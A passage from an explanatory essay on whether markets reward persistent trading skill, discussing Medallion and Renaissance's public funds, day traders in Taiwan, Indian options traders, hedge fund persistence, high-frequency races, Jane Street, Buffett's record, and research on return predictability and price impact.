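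But leverage can't explain the steadiness of Medallion's returns, since it multiplies losses along with gains and leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged. The index in the Larch example earned 5 points a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 15. To make 63 points above the risk-free rate from it, an investor would need almost thirteen times leverage, which would raise the volatility to about 190 points. A fall of 8% in the index would then wipe the investor out, and banks would be unlikely to lend on those terms. Zuckerman told Whyte that Medallion gets ample, cheap leverage because its returns are consistent and its Sharpe ratio is very high.

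### Payment for supplying liquidity

Another explanation is that Medallion is paid for supplying liquidity. A pension fund that must sell a million shares today will accept a slightly lower price from a trader who buys them immediately and resells them over the next few days. A consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper told Whyte that Medallion is a technology business of this type, which needs little capital, and that it should be compared with specialist trading firms. This is a good objection to relying on the percentage returns, because a shop with very little stock can also make 70% a year on its capital.

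The liquidity explanation is less convincing as an argument that Medallion involves no unusual skill. The simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated does little more than provide liquidity, and its average daily return fell by about 90% between 1995 and 2007. Over the same years, Medallion's yearly profit rose from $244 million to $7.1 billion. Some of that growth came from using more leverage and trading in more markets, but a firm that used only the simple strategy would have struggled.

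Supplying liquidity also requires forecasting. Some sellers need cash and others know bad news about the company, and a buyer who can't tell them apart will lose money to the informed ones. Medallion's best years, such as 2000 and 2008, were turbulent, and many investors sold in a hurry. That fits the idea that supplying liquidity is part of Medallion's business. CFA Institute's reviewer, who doubts that quantitative funds do society much good, says they tend to withdraw liquidity when markets need it most. If so, Medallion may also be good at deciding when to withdraw.

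It also matters who takes the other side of Medallion's trades. Simons said a typical counterparty was the manager of a global hedge fund who keeps guessing the direction of the French bond market, and one of his colleagues said, "It's a lot of dentists." Trading profitably against dentists doesn't take extraordinary ability, but other quantitative firms want to trade with them too, so Medallion has to reach each opportunity before those firms do or recognise the ones they miss.

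### The funds for outsiders

Renaissance also runs funds open to anyone with enough money, but they have done much worse than Medallion. The largest, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), opened in 2005. According to BloombergQuint's *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses*, Renaissance never claimed that RIEF would duplicate Medallion. RIEF would hold shares for up to a year and use much less leverage, and its original goal was to beat the S&P 500 by 4 to 6 percentage points a year. By the end of 2020, it had returned 9.1% a year, compared with 9.7% for the index.

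The gap has been enormous in some years. In the following table, RIDA is the Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund, and Medallion's 2018 figure is before fees:

| Period | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 76% | −19% | −32% |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| 2026, to October | not public | 12.3% | 22.4% |

In 2008 and 2009, Medallion made 152% and 75% before fees, while RIEF lost 16% and 6%, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. After the losses of 2020, the firm wrote to clients that falls of 20% to 30% should have been expected at some point, according to *Renaissance Says Losses Should Have Been Expected at Some Point* (2021). BloombergQuint's *Renaissance Clients Exit After Firm’s Anemic Run of Results* reports that clients withdrew a net $1.85 billion in December 2020 alone.

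Results since then have been erratic. RIEF and RIDA both lost money in July 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month amid quant headwinds* (2025). RIEF then had a poor October. It gained 12.65% in November, according to Taub (2025) in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, but was still up only 2.3% for the year, while the S&P 500 had risen about 16%. In October 2026, when many large hedge funds lost heavily, RIEF gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

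Comparing RIEF with the S&P 500 is a little unfair because the fund aims for a beta of 0.4 or lower, according to a regulatory filing quoted in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025). If RIEF had kept its beta at 0.4 since 2005, a benchmark with the same beta would have earned a little under 5% a year, and the fund's 9.1% annual return through 2020 would mean an alpha of more than 4 points. That would be an excellent result for a mutual fund. But on the same assumption, RIEF fell about 27 points short of its benchmark in 2020 alone, and with swings that large, 16 years are too few to tell skill from luck.

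### Time horizon and capacity

The outside funds are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on Medallion. They use the same firm's scientists, computers and decades of data, but they hold positions for much longer and manage more money. One of them, RIEF, had nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020.

Under Grinold's law, the holding period alone can make a large difference to a fund's information ratio. A fund that keeps positions for months instead of days makes perhaps a fiftieth as many independent bets a year. If its forecasts are equally accurate, its information ratio is lower by a factor of √50, or about 7. Medallion's ratio of between 2 and 6.6 would shrink to between 0.3 and 0.9, the range of an ordinary good fund.

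Limited capacity probably explains why the firm doesn't run Medallion's strategy for everyone. The fund's own orders move prices, so the firm has held it near $10 billion since 2010 by paying out the profits. Medallion did absorb one large increase, since it roughly doubled in size around 2010 and its average return before fees fell only from 81% to 72%. But the employees' willingness to take their money out every year is good evidence of a limit, because people earning 38% after fees would presumably leave their money in if they expected the extra dollars to earn nearly as much.

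Another possibility is that Renaissance reserves its best signals for Medallion. It would have good reason to do so, because a $36 billion fund trading on the same signals would move prices against the firm's own employees. In that case, the outside funds' returns understate what the firm could achieve over longer periods.

Medallion is strong evidence that the market leaves room for superior skill in forecasting small price movements over a few days with a limited amount of money. It is much weaker evidence of room for skill in predicting a company's value a year ahead, which most of the managers in the fund studies were trying to do. Medallion's managers, the best short-term forecasters known, have tried something closer to that with outside clients' money, and it is hard to say whether they have much skill at it.

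### A genius or an organisation

Simons was not Medallion's sole inventor, though stories about the fund tend to centre on him. Leonard Baum, who had been a codebreaker with Simons, wrote early models for trading currencies, and the mathematician James Ax found that they also worked for commodities. Peter Brown and Mercer, who later ran the firm together, had worked on speech recognition and machine translation at IBM. CFA Institute's reviewer concludes that Renaissance's returns owed more to Simons's management of difficult, talented people than to his mathematics. Simons could also get in the way, losing faith in the trading system during several bad markets and at least once overriding it with panicked sales.

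Medallion also kept earning high returns as Simons withdrew from it. The fund averaged 64% a year before fees up to 2009. Simons stepped down as chief executive in 2010, and the average over the next nine years was 72%. He gave up the chairmanship in 2021 and died in May 2024, a year in which the fund reportedly made 30%. If the record had depended on one person's judgement, it should have deteriorated more than that.

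The organisation that continued had about 300 people, including 90 with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. Simons said in 2010 that the firm made sure everyone knew what everyone else was doing, "the sooner the better". Such openness is unusual in finance, where traders often hide ideas even from colleagues, and it is only safe if employees rarely leave. Renaissance gives them a powerful reason to stay by letting them invest in Medallion. It has also gone to court to protect its methods. Harvey thinks Renaissance's good ideas have lasted so long because so few people have taken them to competitors.

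The advantage is therefore hard to divide between skill and position. Part of it is reasoning well about data, and part is things that even a cleverer newcomer would lack at first, such as decades of cleaned records, cheap execution, lenders who trust the firm, and capital that won't be withdrawn after a bad week. These are fair evidence for the shallow reading. But the large banks and hedge funds that tried to imitate Medallion could also afford data, computers and physicists, and none is known to have matched its returns for as long on as much money. Harvey predicted in 2020 that machine learning and cheap trading would make it "just a matter of time" before others worked out the algorithms. The 30% return in 2024 may be an early sign of that, depending on whether the figure is before or after fees.

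## Other traders who keep winning or losing

If markets are a deep game, Medallion should be at the top, with other traders below it who reliably beat less skilled ones. If there are no such traders, Medallion's success is more likely due to some special advantage. Mutual funds are a poor place to look for them because fund managers are similar in skill and trade slowly. People who trade every day provide much more evidence.

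### Day traders in Taiwan

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, obtained records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, with a code identifying each trader. Nobody could drop out of these data by closing down or declining to report, so survivorship bias is not a problem. In an average year, about 450,000 individuals bought and sold the same share on the same day at least once. Such day trading made up 17% of the exchange's volume.

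Barber and colleagues took everyone who had day-traded on at least ten days in a year and ranked them by the Sharpe ratio of their daily results after costs. They then measured how each group did in the following year. They included positions still open at the close, because otherwise a trader who sells winners quickly and hangs on to losers would look skilled. In a separate test, they ranked people by how much they had traded. The returns below are daily averages on the value of the trades, adjusted for movements in the market:

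| Group, chosen on the previous year | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with the best results | +0.61% | +0.38% |
| 500 who traded most | +0.14% | −0.07% |
| Tens of thousands with past losses | −0.12% | −0.29% |

The gap between the best group and the past losers is 0.73 percentage points a day before costs. Even at the highest commission the exchange allowed, the best 500 gained 0.24% a day, with a t-statistic of 39. Over 14 years, that is an information ratio of about 10 for the 500 traders as a group, which is higher than Medallion's. But pooling 500 people removes most of the luck, so each trader's returns may have been much less steady than the group's.

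About 20% of day traders made money after costs in a typical year, but only the top 4,000, fewer than 1%, made reliable gains the next year. With the highest commissions, that number drops to 1,000. Across all day traders, 6.6% made money two years running, compared with the 3.9% expected from luck. A winner therefore had about a one-in-three chance of winning again, compared with about one in five for all day traders.

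The kind of speed that high-speed firms rely on can't have mattered much, because the exchange matched orders only once or twice every 90 seconds. Borrowing doesn't explain the returns either, since Barber and colleagues measured them on the full value of each trade. The winners also weren't mainly collecting a fee for supplying liquidity, because nearly two thirds of their trades came from aggressive orders, which are meant to trade immediately instead of waiting for someone else to accept a price.

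The remaining explanations are better information or better use of it. The best traders earned more in small and volatile shares, which are hard to value, and in the days around earnings announcements. They also tended to concentrate on a few companies. This pattern is consistent with close study of those companies, but also with inside information, which Barber and colleagues can't rule out. Some of the gap may therefore come from rule-breaking rather than skill.

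The losers' results are easier to interpret because these traders lost money even before costs, as the deep reading predicts. In an earlier study, the same researchers estimated the total losses of Taiwan's individual investors at more than 2% of the country's annual GDP from 1995 to 1999.

### Options trading in India

India has a newer and much larger group of losing traders. Most of them trade options, contracts that pay off only if a share price or index passes a set level. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, studied this market for the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national regulator. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individual traders lost money after costs. In a sample covering about 90% of individual traders, the net loss was 917 billion rupees, or roughly $10 billion.

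Before costs, trading in options and futures is close to zero-sum, so someone else must have gained most of what individuals lost. Patankar and Rath traced these transfers for the whole market:

| Type of trader | Profit before costs, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individuals | −722 billion rupees |
| Firms trading their own money | +445 billion rupees |
| Foreign funds | +139 billion rupees |
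| Other companies | +81 billion rupees |

Among foreign funds and firms trading their own money, those that used algorithms made about 99% of the gains over two years. This figure is less informative than it seems, because Patankar and Rath counted anyone who had placed even one algorithmic order in the year as an algorithm user. But the direction of the transfer is clear, and individuals again lost far more than their costs.

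Poor forecasting may explain only part of these losses. In the same year, 59% of trading in index options took place on the day the contracts expired, when a small stake can multiply within hours. Someone who buys such an option like a lottery ticket may knowingly accept bad odds. The firm that sells it only needs to know what it is worth, which takes competence but no great foresight.

Among firms trading with their own money, the ten that traded most earned 74.5% of the profit. Nearly all of the group's profit came from options, and these ten did about 85% of its options trading. Their smaller rivals therefore seem to have made more per rupee traded, which suggests that the ten earned their large share through volume rather than better trades.

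It is also hard to find different levels of skill among the individual traders. The 20 who traded most lost 770 million rupees between them, though heavy trading is no proof of ability. In most recent years, about 90% of all individual traders lost money. According to Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, the rate was also about 90% among those who had lost for two years running and kept trading, so knowing that a trader had lost before added almost nothing to a prediction based on the average.

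### Hedge funds and their missing records

Hedge funds take money from institutions and wealthy people, and can borrow, short shares and trade almost anything. They have mostly been free to keep their results private, so researchers rely on databases to which funds report voluntarily. This distorts the records in several ways:

- A fund often joins a database after a good run and uploads its earlier returns too. Funds that began badly tend not to join. This is called backfill bias.
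- A fund may stop reporting because it is failing, which hides bad results, or because it has all the clients it wants, which hides good ones.
- A fund that owns rarely traded assets may value them at old prices, which makes its returns look smoother than they are.
- The most successful funds may never report, since they have no need to advertise.

Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2010), in *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?*, tried to correct for most of these problems. They deleted each fund's returns from before it joined the database, adjusted for stale prices, and estimated how funds that left the database would probably have performed. They compared each fund with others of the same style as well as with the market, so that a good period for one style would not be mistaken for skill. Then they checked whether a fund's alpha over three years predicted its alpha over the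 next three.

In a 2007 draft, Jagannathan and colleagues estimated that on average 23% of a hedge fund's outperformance carried over to the next period. The figure was 45% among the top third of funds and 72% among the top tenth. They found no persistence among the worst. Carhart found the opposite for mutual funds, where persistence was strongest among the worst performers. The persistence among good hedge funds fits the idea that money flowing into a good fund removes only part of its advantage.

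The advantage has since shrunk. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2024), in *Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence*, reproduced the main findings, then extended the test to June 2020, using six databases. In the later data, the top tenth of funds by Jagannathan's measure no longer had a reliably positive alpha. The top tenth by a measure that Kosowski, Naik and Teo published in 2007 still did, but its alpha after fees fell from 6.3% a year in 1994–2002 to 2.9% in 2003–2020. When Bollen and colleagues gave larger funds more weight, the later alpha was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so small funds probably earned much of the 2.9%.

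Bollen and colleagues attribute this to fund size. Among funds with good records, the larger ones later did worse. Tests that mix skilled and unskilled funds tend to miss this effect. They also cite evidence that the best funds stay out of the databases. If so, 2.9% understates what the top funds earn.

The returns of Citadel and Millennium, two of the strongest American firms, are known mainly from figures that investors pass to the press. Millennium has reportedly had one losing year, 2008, since it opened in 1989. Citadel's main funds lost about 55% in 2008 but made money in every year from 2009 to 2025. Selection is also a problem, since few people would ask about these firms if they had failed.

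Both are "multi-manager" firms, which divide their money among many small teams and quickly take it away from teams that lose. This structure can produce a steady record without any outstanding forecaster. Suppose each of 100 teams has an unremarkable information ratio of 0.3. If their results were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.3 × √100 = 3. Real teams' bets overlap, as the losses at quantitative funds in August 2007 showed, so the true gain is smaller. Much of the skill in such a firm lies in choosing managers, limiting their risks and persuading banks to lend cheaply. Clients also pay for the firm's data and staff, which a small rival could not match.

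### Firms that compete on speed

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) studied 16 such firms using the Swedish financial regulator's records of all trades in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The median firm earned 6,990 kronor (about $900) a day from these shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.61. A firm at the 90th percentile earned 61,354 kronor a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 11.1.

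Baron and colleagues measured a firm's speed by how quickly it sent an aggressive order in a share after another trader accepted one of its posted offers in that share. They took the firm's quickest responses as its reaction time. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

A firm's earnings depended on its speed relative to other firms. After allowing for differences in how the firms traded, Baron and colleagues estimated that the fastest firm earned around five times as much as those outside the top five. Once they accounted for a firm's speed rank, its absolute speed did not reliably help predict its earnings. Two upgrades to the exchange's connections provided a rough experiment by moving some firms up the ranking and others down. Those that moved up gained more revenue, though the comparison included only seven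 cases.

Yet the fastest firms did not reliably earn more per krona traded. They captured more opportunities but were no better at judging them. A lead of a few microseconds can therefore produce a gap in profits that looks like a vast difference in ability. Revenue stayed just as concentrated over the five years, even though new firms entered. The newcomers were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

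Speed can also make a firm's profits very steady. Virtu, one of the firms in the sample, told prospective shareholders that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. A high Sharpe ratio is good evidence against luck, but it doesn't show whether a firm forecasts well or places its orders faster than others.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates what the races are worth, using nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015. The messages include failed orders, whereas ordinary market data record only successful ones and so omit the losers of each race.

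A race starts when a public signal makes a posted price out of date. If the price of an American share-index contract jumps in Chicago, for example, related British shares are briefly too cheap in London. Several firms try to buy them at the old price, while the firms that posted it try to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm wins even if they all react to the same news with equally good equipment.

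Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. An average race was worth about £2. Races made up 22% of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The same six accounted for 87% of the race losses, so they seem to dominate by entering nearly every race rather than by winning an unusual share of those they enter.

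The profits from racing come to about $5 billion a year when scaled up to the world's stock markets. Little of that rewards insight into what a share is worth, because the signal is public and obvious. The profits depend on the exchange's rule for processing orders, and Aquilina and colleagues argue that processing orders in frequent batches would remove them. The Taiwanese exchange already worked in a similar way, matching orders once or twice every 90 seconds, and its best day traders still made money, so skilled traders can also win repeatedly without racing.

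### Jane Street

Jane Street, an American company founded in 2000, has the largest known trading income of any single firm, far more than the total from all those races. As a market maker, it continually offers to buy and sell securities and earns the small difference between the two prices. It took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, or about $11 million for each of its 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Its trading revenue was 11% more than that of JPMorgan Chase, its nearest rival. Medallion averaged about $7 billion a year in trading profit from 2010 to 2018.

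Bloomberg reports that rising valuations of Jane Street's stakes in private companies lifted its profits, so some of the $39.6 billion did not come from outwitting other traders day to day. The firm also has advantages that come from its funding and size. The reporter Anirban Sen notes that Jane Street has taken no outside money, so it can hold large positions until they pay off, some for weeks or months. As a large market maker, it also sees more requests to buy and sell than smaller firms do, which gives it information they lack.

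Jane Street needs skill to avoid losing money to better-informed traders, as Medallion does when it supplies liquidity. But we can't tell from the published totals how much of Jane Street's results come from that skill and how much from its capital.

In July 2025 SEBI accused Jane Street of making part of its money by manipulation. The alleged method worked as follows:

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought large amounts of Indian bank shares and futures on them, which pushed up an index of those banks.
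2. While the index was high, it built a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell.
3. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index back down. The trades in shares and futures lost money, but the options gained far more.

On the most profitable day SEBI described, in January 2024, Jane Street lost about $7 million on the first kind of trade and made about $88 million on the options. In July 2025, SEBI temporarily barred the firm from Indian markets and ordered it to hand over about $565 million in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied wrongdoing and described the trades as ordinary arbitrage between an index and its options. The firm deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal.

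If SEBI's accusation against Jane Street is right, the trades required no forecast, since a firm that can move the index knows where it will go next. But SEBI demanded only about 13% of the $4.3 billion it calculated that Jane Street made in India from January 2023 to March 2025. Even if the whole claim holds, most of those profits need another explanation, which could include pricing options better than the individuals who bought them.

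### Buffett and the coin-flippers

Long-term investors make far fewer decisions than these firms, so luck is harder to rule out. In 1984 Jensen, whose study had found so little skill among mutual funds, debated Warren Buffett at a Columbia University conference. Jensen argued that if many analysts did nothing but flip coins, a few would toss ten heads in a row.

Buffett accepted that chance alone would produce some long winning streaks. If 225 million Americans each called a coin toss every morning and dropped out when they were wrong, about 215 of them would have made 20 correct calls after 20 days. The same would happen with 225 million orangutans, he said, but if 40 of the winners came from one zoo in Omaha, a sensible person would ask what the keeper was feeding them. He then presented the records of nine successful investors, most of whom had learned from Benjamin Graham, who taught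 students at Columbia to buy shares for less than the underlying business was worth. Buffett said that the investors mostly held different shares, and that he had identified most of these investors years before.

The nine records Buffett presented are good evidence against the claim that the winners were scattered at random, but weaker evidence of individual skill. Buffett chose which records to include, and Graham had many other students. The group also shared a style that did well for decades, so the records are not independent.

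Results after 1984 make a fairer test, because by then everyone at the conference knew whose record was in question. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company, rose from about $1,275 at the end of 1984 to about $244,000 at the end of 2016. That is nearly 18% a year, compared with about 11% for the S&P 500 with dividends included.

Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen analysed Buffett's record at Berkshire Hathaway in a 2018 paper, *Buffett's Alpha*. From late 1976 to early 2017, Berkshire had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the American market, and an information ratio of 0.64. Over 40 years, that information ratio gives a t-statistic of about 4, just enough to remain significant after allowing for the thousands of funds from which Berkshire could have been picked. The high-speed firms have much higher ratios, so they could show skill with confidence in months, while Buffett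 needed a whole career.

Three things account for most of Buffett's record. He bought cheap shares in safe, high-quality companies, and such shares have tended to do better than their risk would suggest. Berkshire also borrowed, holding about $1.70 of investments for each dollar of its own. The borrowing was unusually cheap because about a third of it came from Berkshire's insurance businesses, whose customers pay premiums long before they make claims. Berkshire's shareholders can sell their shares but can't withdraw money from the company, so Buffett never had to sell investments in a panic.

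Once Frazzini and colleagues included benchmarks for safe and high-quality shares, Buffett's remaining alpha was too small to distinguish from zero. (Frazzini's co-authors, Kabiller and Pedersen, are principals at AQR, which sells funds based on similar rules.) This result suggests that others could have copied Buffett's advantage. But he started using the ideas behind those benchmarks decades before researchers described them, and working out a good rule early and keeping to it for 40 years is surely a skill. Berkshire's shares in listed companies did better than the businesses it owned outright, which suggests that choosing investments mattered more than managing them.

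### How many steps there are

By the 60% rule of Cauwet and colleagues, the number of levels among traders depends on whether a match lasts a day or a decade. It is more useful to count the groups whose later results reliably differ, and the Taiwanese data support three. Habitual losers lose money even before costs. The most active traders forecast well enough to gain before costs but not after, and the average mutual fund manager does roughly the same. A small group gains after costs. Finer divisions are possible. At the highest commissions, the best 500 day traders earned three times as much per day as the next 500. But any two individuals from neighbouring groups would be hard to tell apart.

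A fourth group ranks above these and includes Medallion, Jane Street, the fastest high-frequency firms and probably the best multi-manager hedge funds. There is little evidence that any of these firms reliably beats the others, because they trade at different speeds, in different markets and with different amounts of money. The large gaps recorded among high-speed firms come mostly from their places in a queue.

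This fourth group also surpasses the previous one more in scale than in accuracy. The best Taiwanese day traders made 0.6% before costs on the value of a day's trades, whereas Medallion earns only about 5 or 6% a year on its positions. But Medallion and Jane Street can keep finding a small advantage on billions of dollars, which the day traders could not do.

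## Limits on trading profit: noise and market size

Two things limit what any trader can earn. Part of every price movement comes from news that nobody could have foreseen, which limits how accurate a forecast can be. The trader's own orders also move the price, which limits how much money even an accurate forecast can make. Someone forecasting next month's return on the whole American stock market faces the first limit, because that market can absorb enormous orders but is very hard to predict. The best Taiwanese day traders probably faced the second, since they did best in small companies' shares, which are hard to buy in large amounts.

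### Why a little accuracy is valuable

Researchers usually score return forecasts with a number called the out-of-sample R². For each month, the forecaster uses only data from earlier months. The score compares the forecast with a simple rival, the average of all past returns:

R² = 1 − (sum of the forecast's squared errors) / (sum of the past average's squared errors).

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that is only as accurate as the past average scores 0%. Negative scores are common because a formula can fit old data closely and still fail on new data.

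Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested simple forecasts of American stock returns based on variables such as dividends, company earnings and interest rates. Between 1927 and 2005, many of these forecasts were less accurate than the past average return. Results improved when they excluded forecasts that made little economic sense, such as predictions that shares would return less than government debt. Even so, their most successful approach had an out-of-sample R² of only 0.24% to 0.97% for monthly returns.

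The way to judge such a score is to compare it with the market's Sharpe ratio. Let *S* be the monthly Sharpe ratio. For an investor who balances risk against return and always holds the same proportion of shares, the average return above the risk-free rate is proportional to *S*². If the investor instead adjusts the proportion each month to suit the forecast, it is proportional to

(*S*² + R²) / (1 − R²).

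When both numbers are small, the forecast therefore raises the investor's average return above the risk-free rate by a fraction of about R²/*S*².

From 1871 to 2005, the monthly Sharpe ratio *S* was 0.108, so *S*² was about 1.2%. One forecast, which compared share prices with company earnings over the previous ten years, had an R² of 0.43%. Since 0.43/1.2 is 0.36, an investor using it would have earned over a third more. Some of the extra return compensates the investor for taking more risk in promising months. By the same formula, the annual Sharpe ratio rises less, from 0.37 to about 0.44.

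A monthly R² of 20% would give an annual Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.5 from one decision a month about one asset. Campbell and Thompson consider such results "too profitable to believe" and advise investors to suspect a mistake.

Low scores also make real predictors hard to recognise. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, a working-paper version of the same study, Campbell and Thompson show that a stable predictor of returns can still do badly out of sample for a long time.

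### Forecasts from machine learning

Forecasting thousands of separate shares gives a trader many more bets than forecasting the market. The benchmark study, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), covered nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. It trained several kinds of model on 94 facts about each company, along with its industry and the state of the economy, and tested their forecasts on the last 30 years. It compared them with a forecast of zero, because a single share's past average return is too erratic to be useful.

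An ordinary regression on all the predictors scored about −3.5% a month because it fitted a great deal of noise as if it were signal. The best neural network scored 0.40%, roughly a correlation of 0.06 between forecast and outcome. That is a weak correlation, but a forecaster can apply it across thousands of shares. Buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest gave an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs, with larger companies weighted more heavily. With all companies weighted equally, the ratio was 2.45, which means much of the profit came from small companies.

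Later studies mostly agree that machine learning beats older methods but disagree about how much of the gain a trader could keep. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found that profits fell considerably when they left out the smallest companies, companies in financial distress or turbulent periods. Frequent trading also made the strategies expensive. The forecasts still helped investors choose shares to buy, even in recent years. Hindsight is another problem, because many of the 94 facts came from research published during the test period, so a trader in 1987 would not have known to collect them.

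Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) reported in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with thousands of parameters could outperform simple ones at predicting returns for the market as a whole, even with only 12 months of training data. Nagel (2025) replied that such a model averages the past year's returns, with more weight on recent months and smaller bets in volatile times. On this view, the model learned nothing from its predictors and resembles a simple momentum rule that happened to work well.

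### What traders cannot learn from past returns

A low score for predicting returns can mean that returns are mostly random or that nobody has enough data to find the pattern. *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (Da, Nagel and Xiu, 2024) separates these explanations by comparing the best Sharpe ratio a trader could achieve by learning from past returns with the ratio of a trader who already knew every share's true alpha.

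A hypothetical market of 1,000 shares shows why the two can differ so much. Each share has a true alpha of either +3% or −3% a year and independent swings of 30% a year. Someone who knew all the alphas could buy the good shares and short the bad ones. Each bet would have an information ratio of 3/30, or 0.1, but all the bets combined would have a ratio of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2.

Now suppose a trader has to estimate the alphas from five years of returns. Each estimate has a standard error of 30/√5, or 13.4 points, more than four times the alpha. The trader gets the sign right for only about 59% of the shares. Betting in proportion to the estimates gives a combined ratio of about 0.7. With 50 years of data, the ratio would be only about 1.8, even if the alphas never changed.

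Real American shares seem to be much like this. Da and colleagues studied monthly returns from 1965 to 2020, estimating alphas over five years at a time. Only 7.6% of the estimates had t-statistics above 2 or below -2, when luck alone would produce about 5%. The best achievable Sharpe ratio was below 0.7, while the ratio with perfect knowledge averaged more than 4.8 and reached 16 in some periods. They also tested 1,273 portfolios based on published patterns, which should carry more information about alpha than the returns of single shares. The achievable ratio was again below 0.7, compared with 5 to 20 with perfect knowledge.

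Competition can't remove mispricing that traders are unable to find. Prices can therefore stay wrong even if every trader is rational and well funded and uses the best statistical methods.

The ceiling of 0.7 applies only to some kinds of trading. Da and colleagues exclude high-frequency traders and anyone who replaces much of a portfolio daily, and they mention a deep-learning strategy that does much better by exploiting price reversals over days or weeks. Short-term traders see the results of their forecasts sooner and can test them far more often, which helps explain how Medallion's Sharpe ratio can be so much higher. The ceiling also assumes that traders learn only from returns and a standard set of facts about companies. In the invented market, research as informative about each share as another 45 years of returns would raise the ratio from 0.7 to 1.8. A more capable trader could therefore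 exceed the ceiling by understanding the companies better, but not by analysing the same returns more cleverly.

### Estimating the predictability that nobody has found

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to measure how predictable the American market really is. A flexible model fitted to too little data will copy some of the noise into its forecasts. The resulting extra error, *L*, depends only on the model and its predictors, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing whether the returns are predictable. The true R², which someone who knew the real pattern would achieve, is then at least

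(measured R² + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 0.5. If returns were pure noise, the model's R² would be about −50%. A measured R² of −20% is poor, but it is better than that, so returns must contain some real signal. By the formula, the true R² is at least 20%.

Chen and colleagues fitted models with up to 20,000 artificial predictors to monthly data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on 1990 to 2024. They used two versions of the model, which give separate minimum values. Some of the results are as follows:

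| Monthly series | Minimum true R² (two versions) | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the American market | 9% and 19% | 2% |
| Ratio of dividends to share prices | 24% and 33% | 2% |
| Ratio of earnings to share prices | 26% and 38% | 15% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0% and 10% | 10% |
| Inflation | 0% and 0% | 0% |

(For each series, the target is the part of its movement that its own previous value does not explain.)

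The method passes some checks. In simulations with a known amount of predictability, the minimum stayed below the true figure, and in real data, better models tended to be able to forecast the series with high minimums. But the reported minimums are the highest found across many model sizes, so some may be too high by luck. The formula also requires noise to be independent from month to month and constant in size, which is true of market data only after some adjustment.

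If the 19% estimate is right, the data contain Campbell and Thompson's "too profitable to believe" forecast, but no one has been able to learn it. Chen and colleagues allow that a different kind of model might find the pattern, or that there may never be enough months of data to find it. The estimate is less certain than Da and colleagues' result for individual shares because it depends on one market's history. Both studies imply that low forecasting scores are weak evidence that prices can't be predicted any better.

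### The square-root law of price impact

The second limit concerns money. In the Hazel Foods example, every extra 100,000 shares raised the price by the same amount. Real price impact grows more slowly than the size of the order. Traders normally split a large order into many small ones over minutes or days, and the price moves by about

impact = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*),

where *Q* is the size of the whole order, *V* is the market's daily trading volume in that share, σ is the share's daily volatility and *Y* is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

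Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this on every frequently traded share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, using records that identified each trading account. They estimated the power of *Q* from the data; an exact square root would give 0.5. The estimates averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for a small bias in the method, and *Y* averaged 0.84. In a much smaller test, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) also found that a square root fitted price impact in Apple's shares far better than a straight line.

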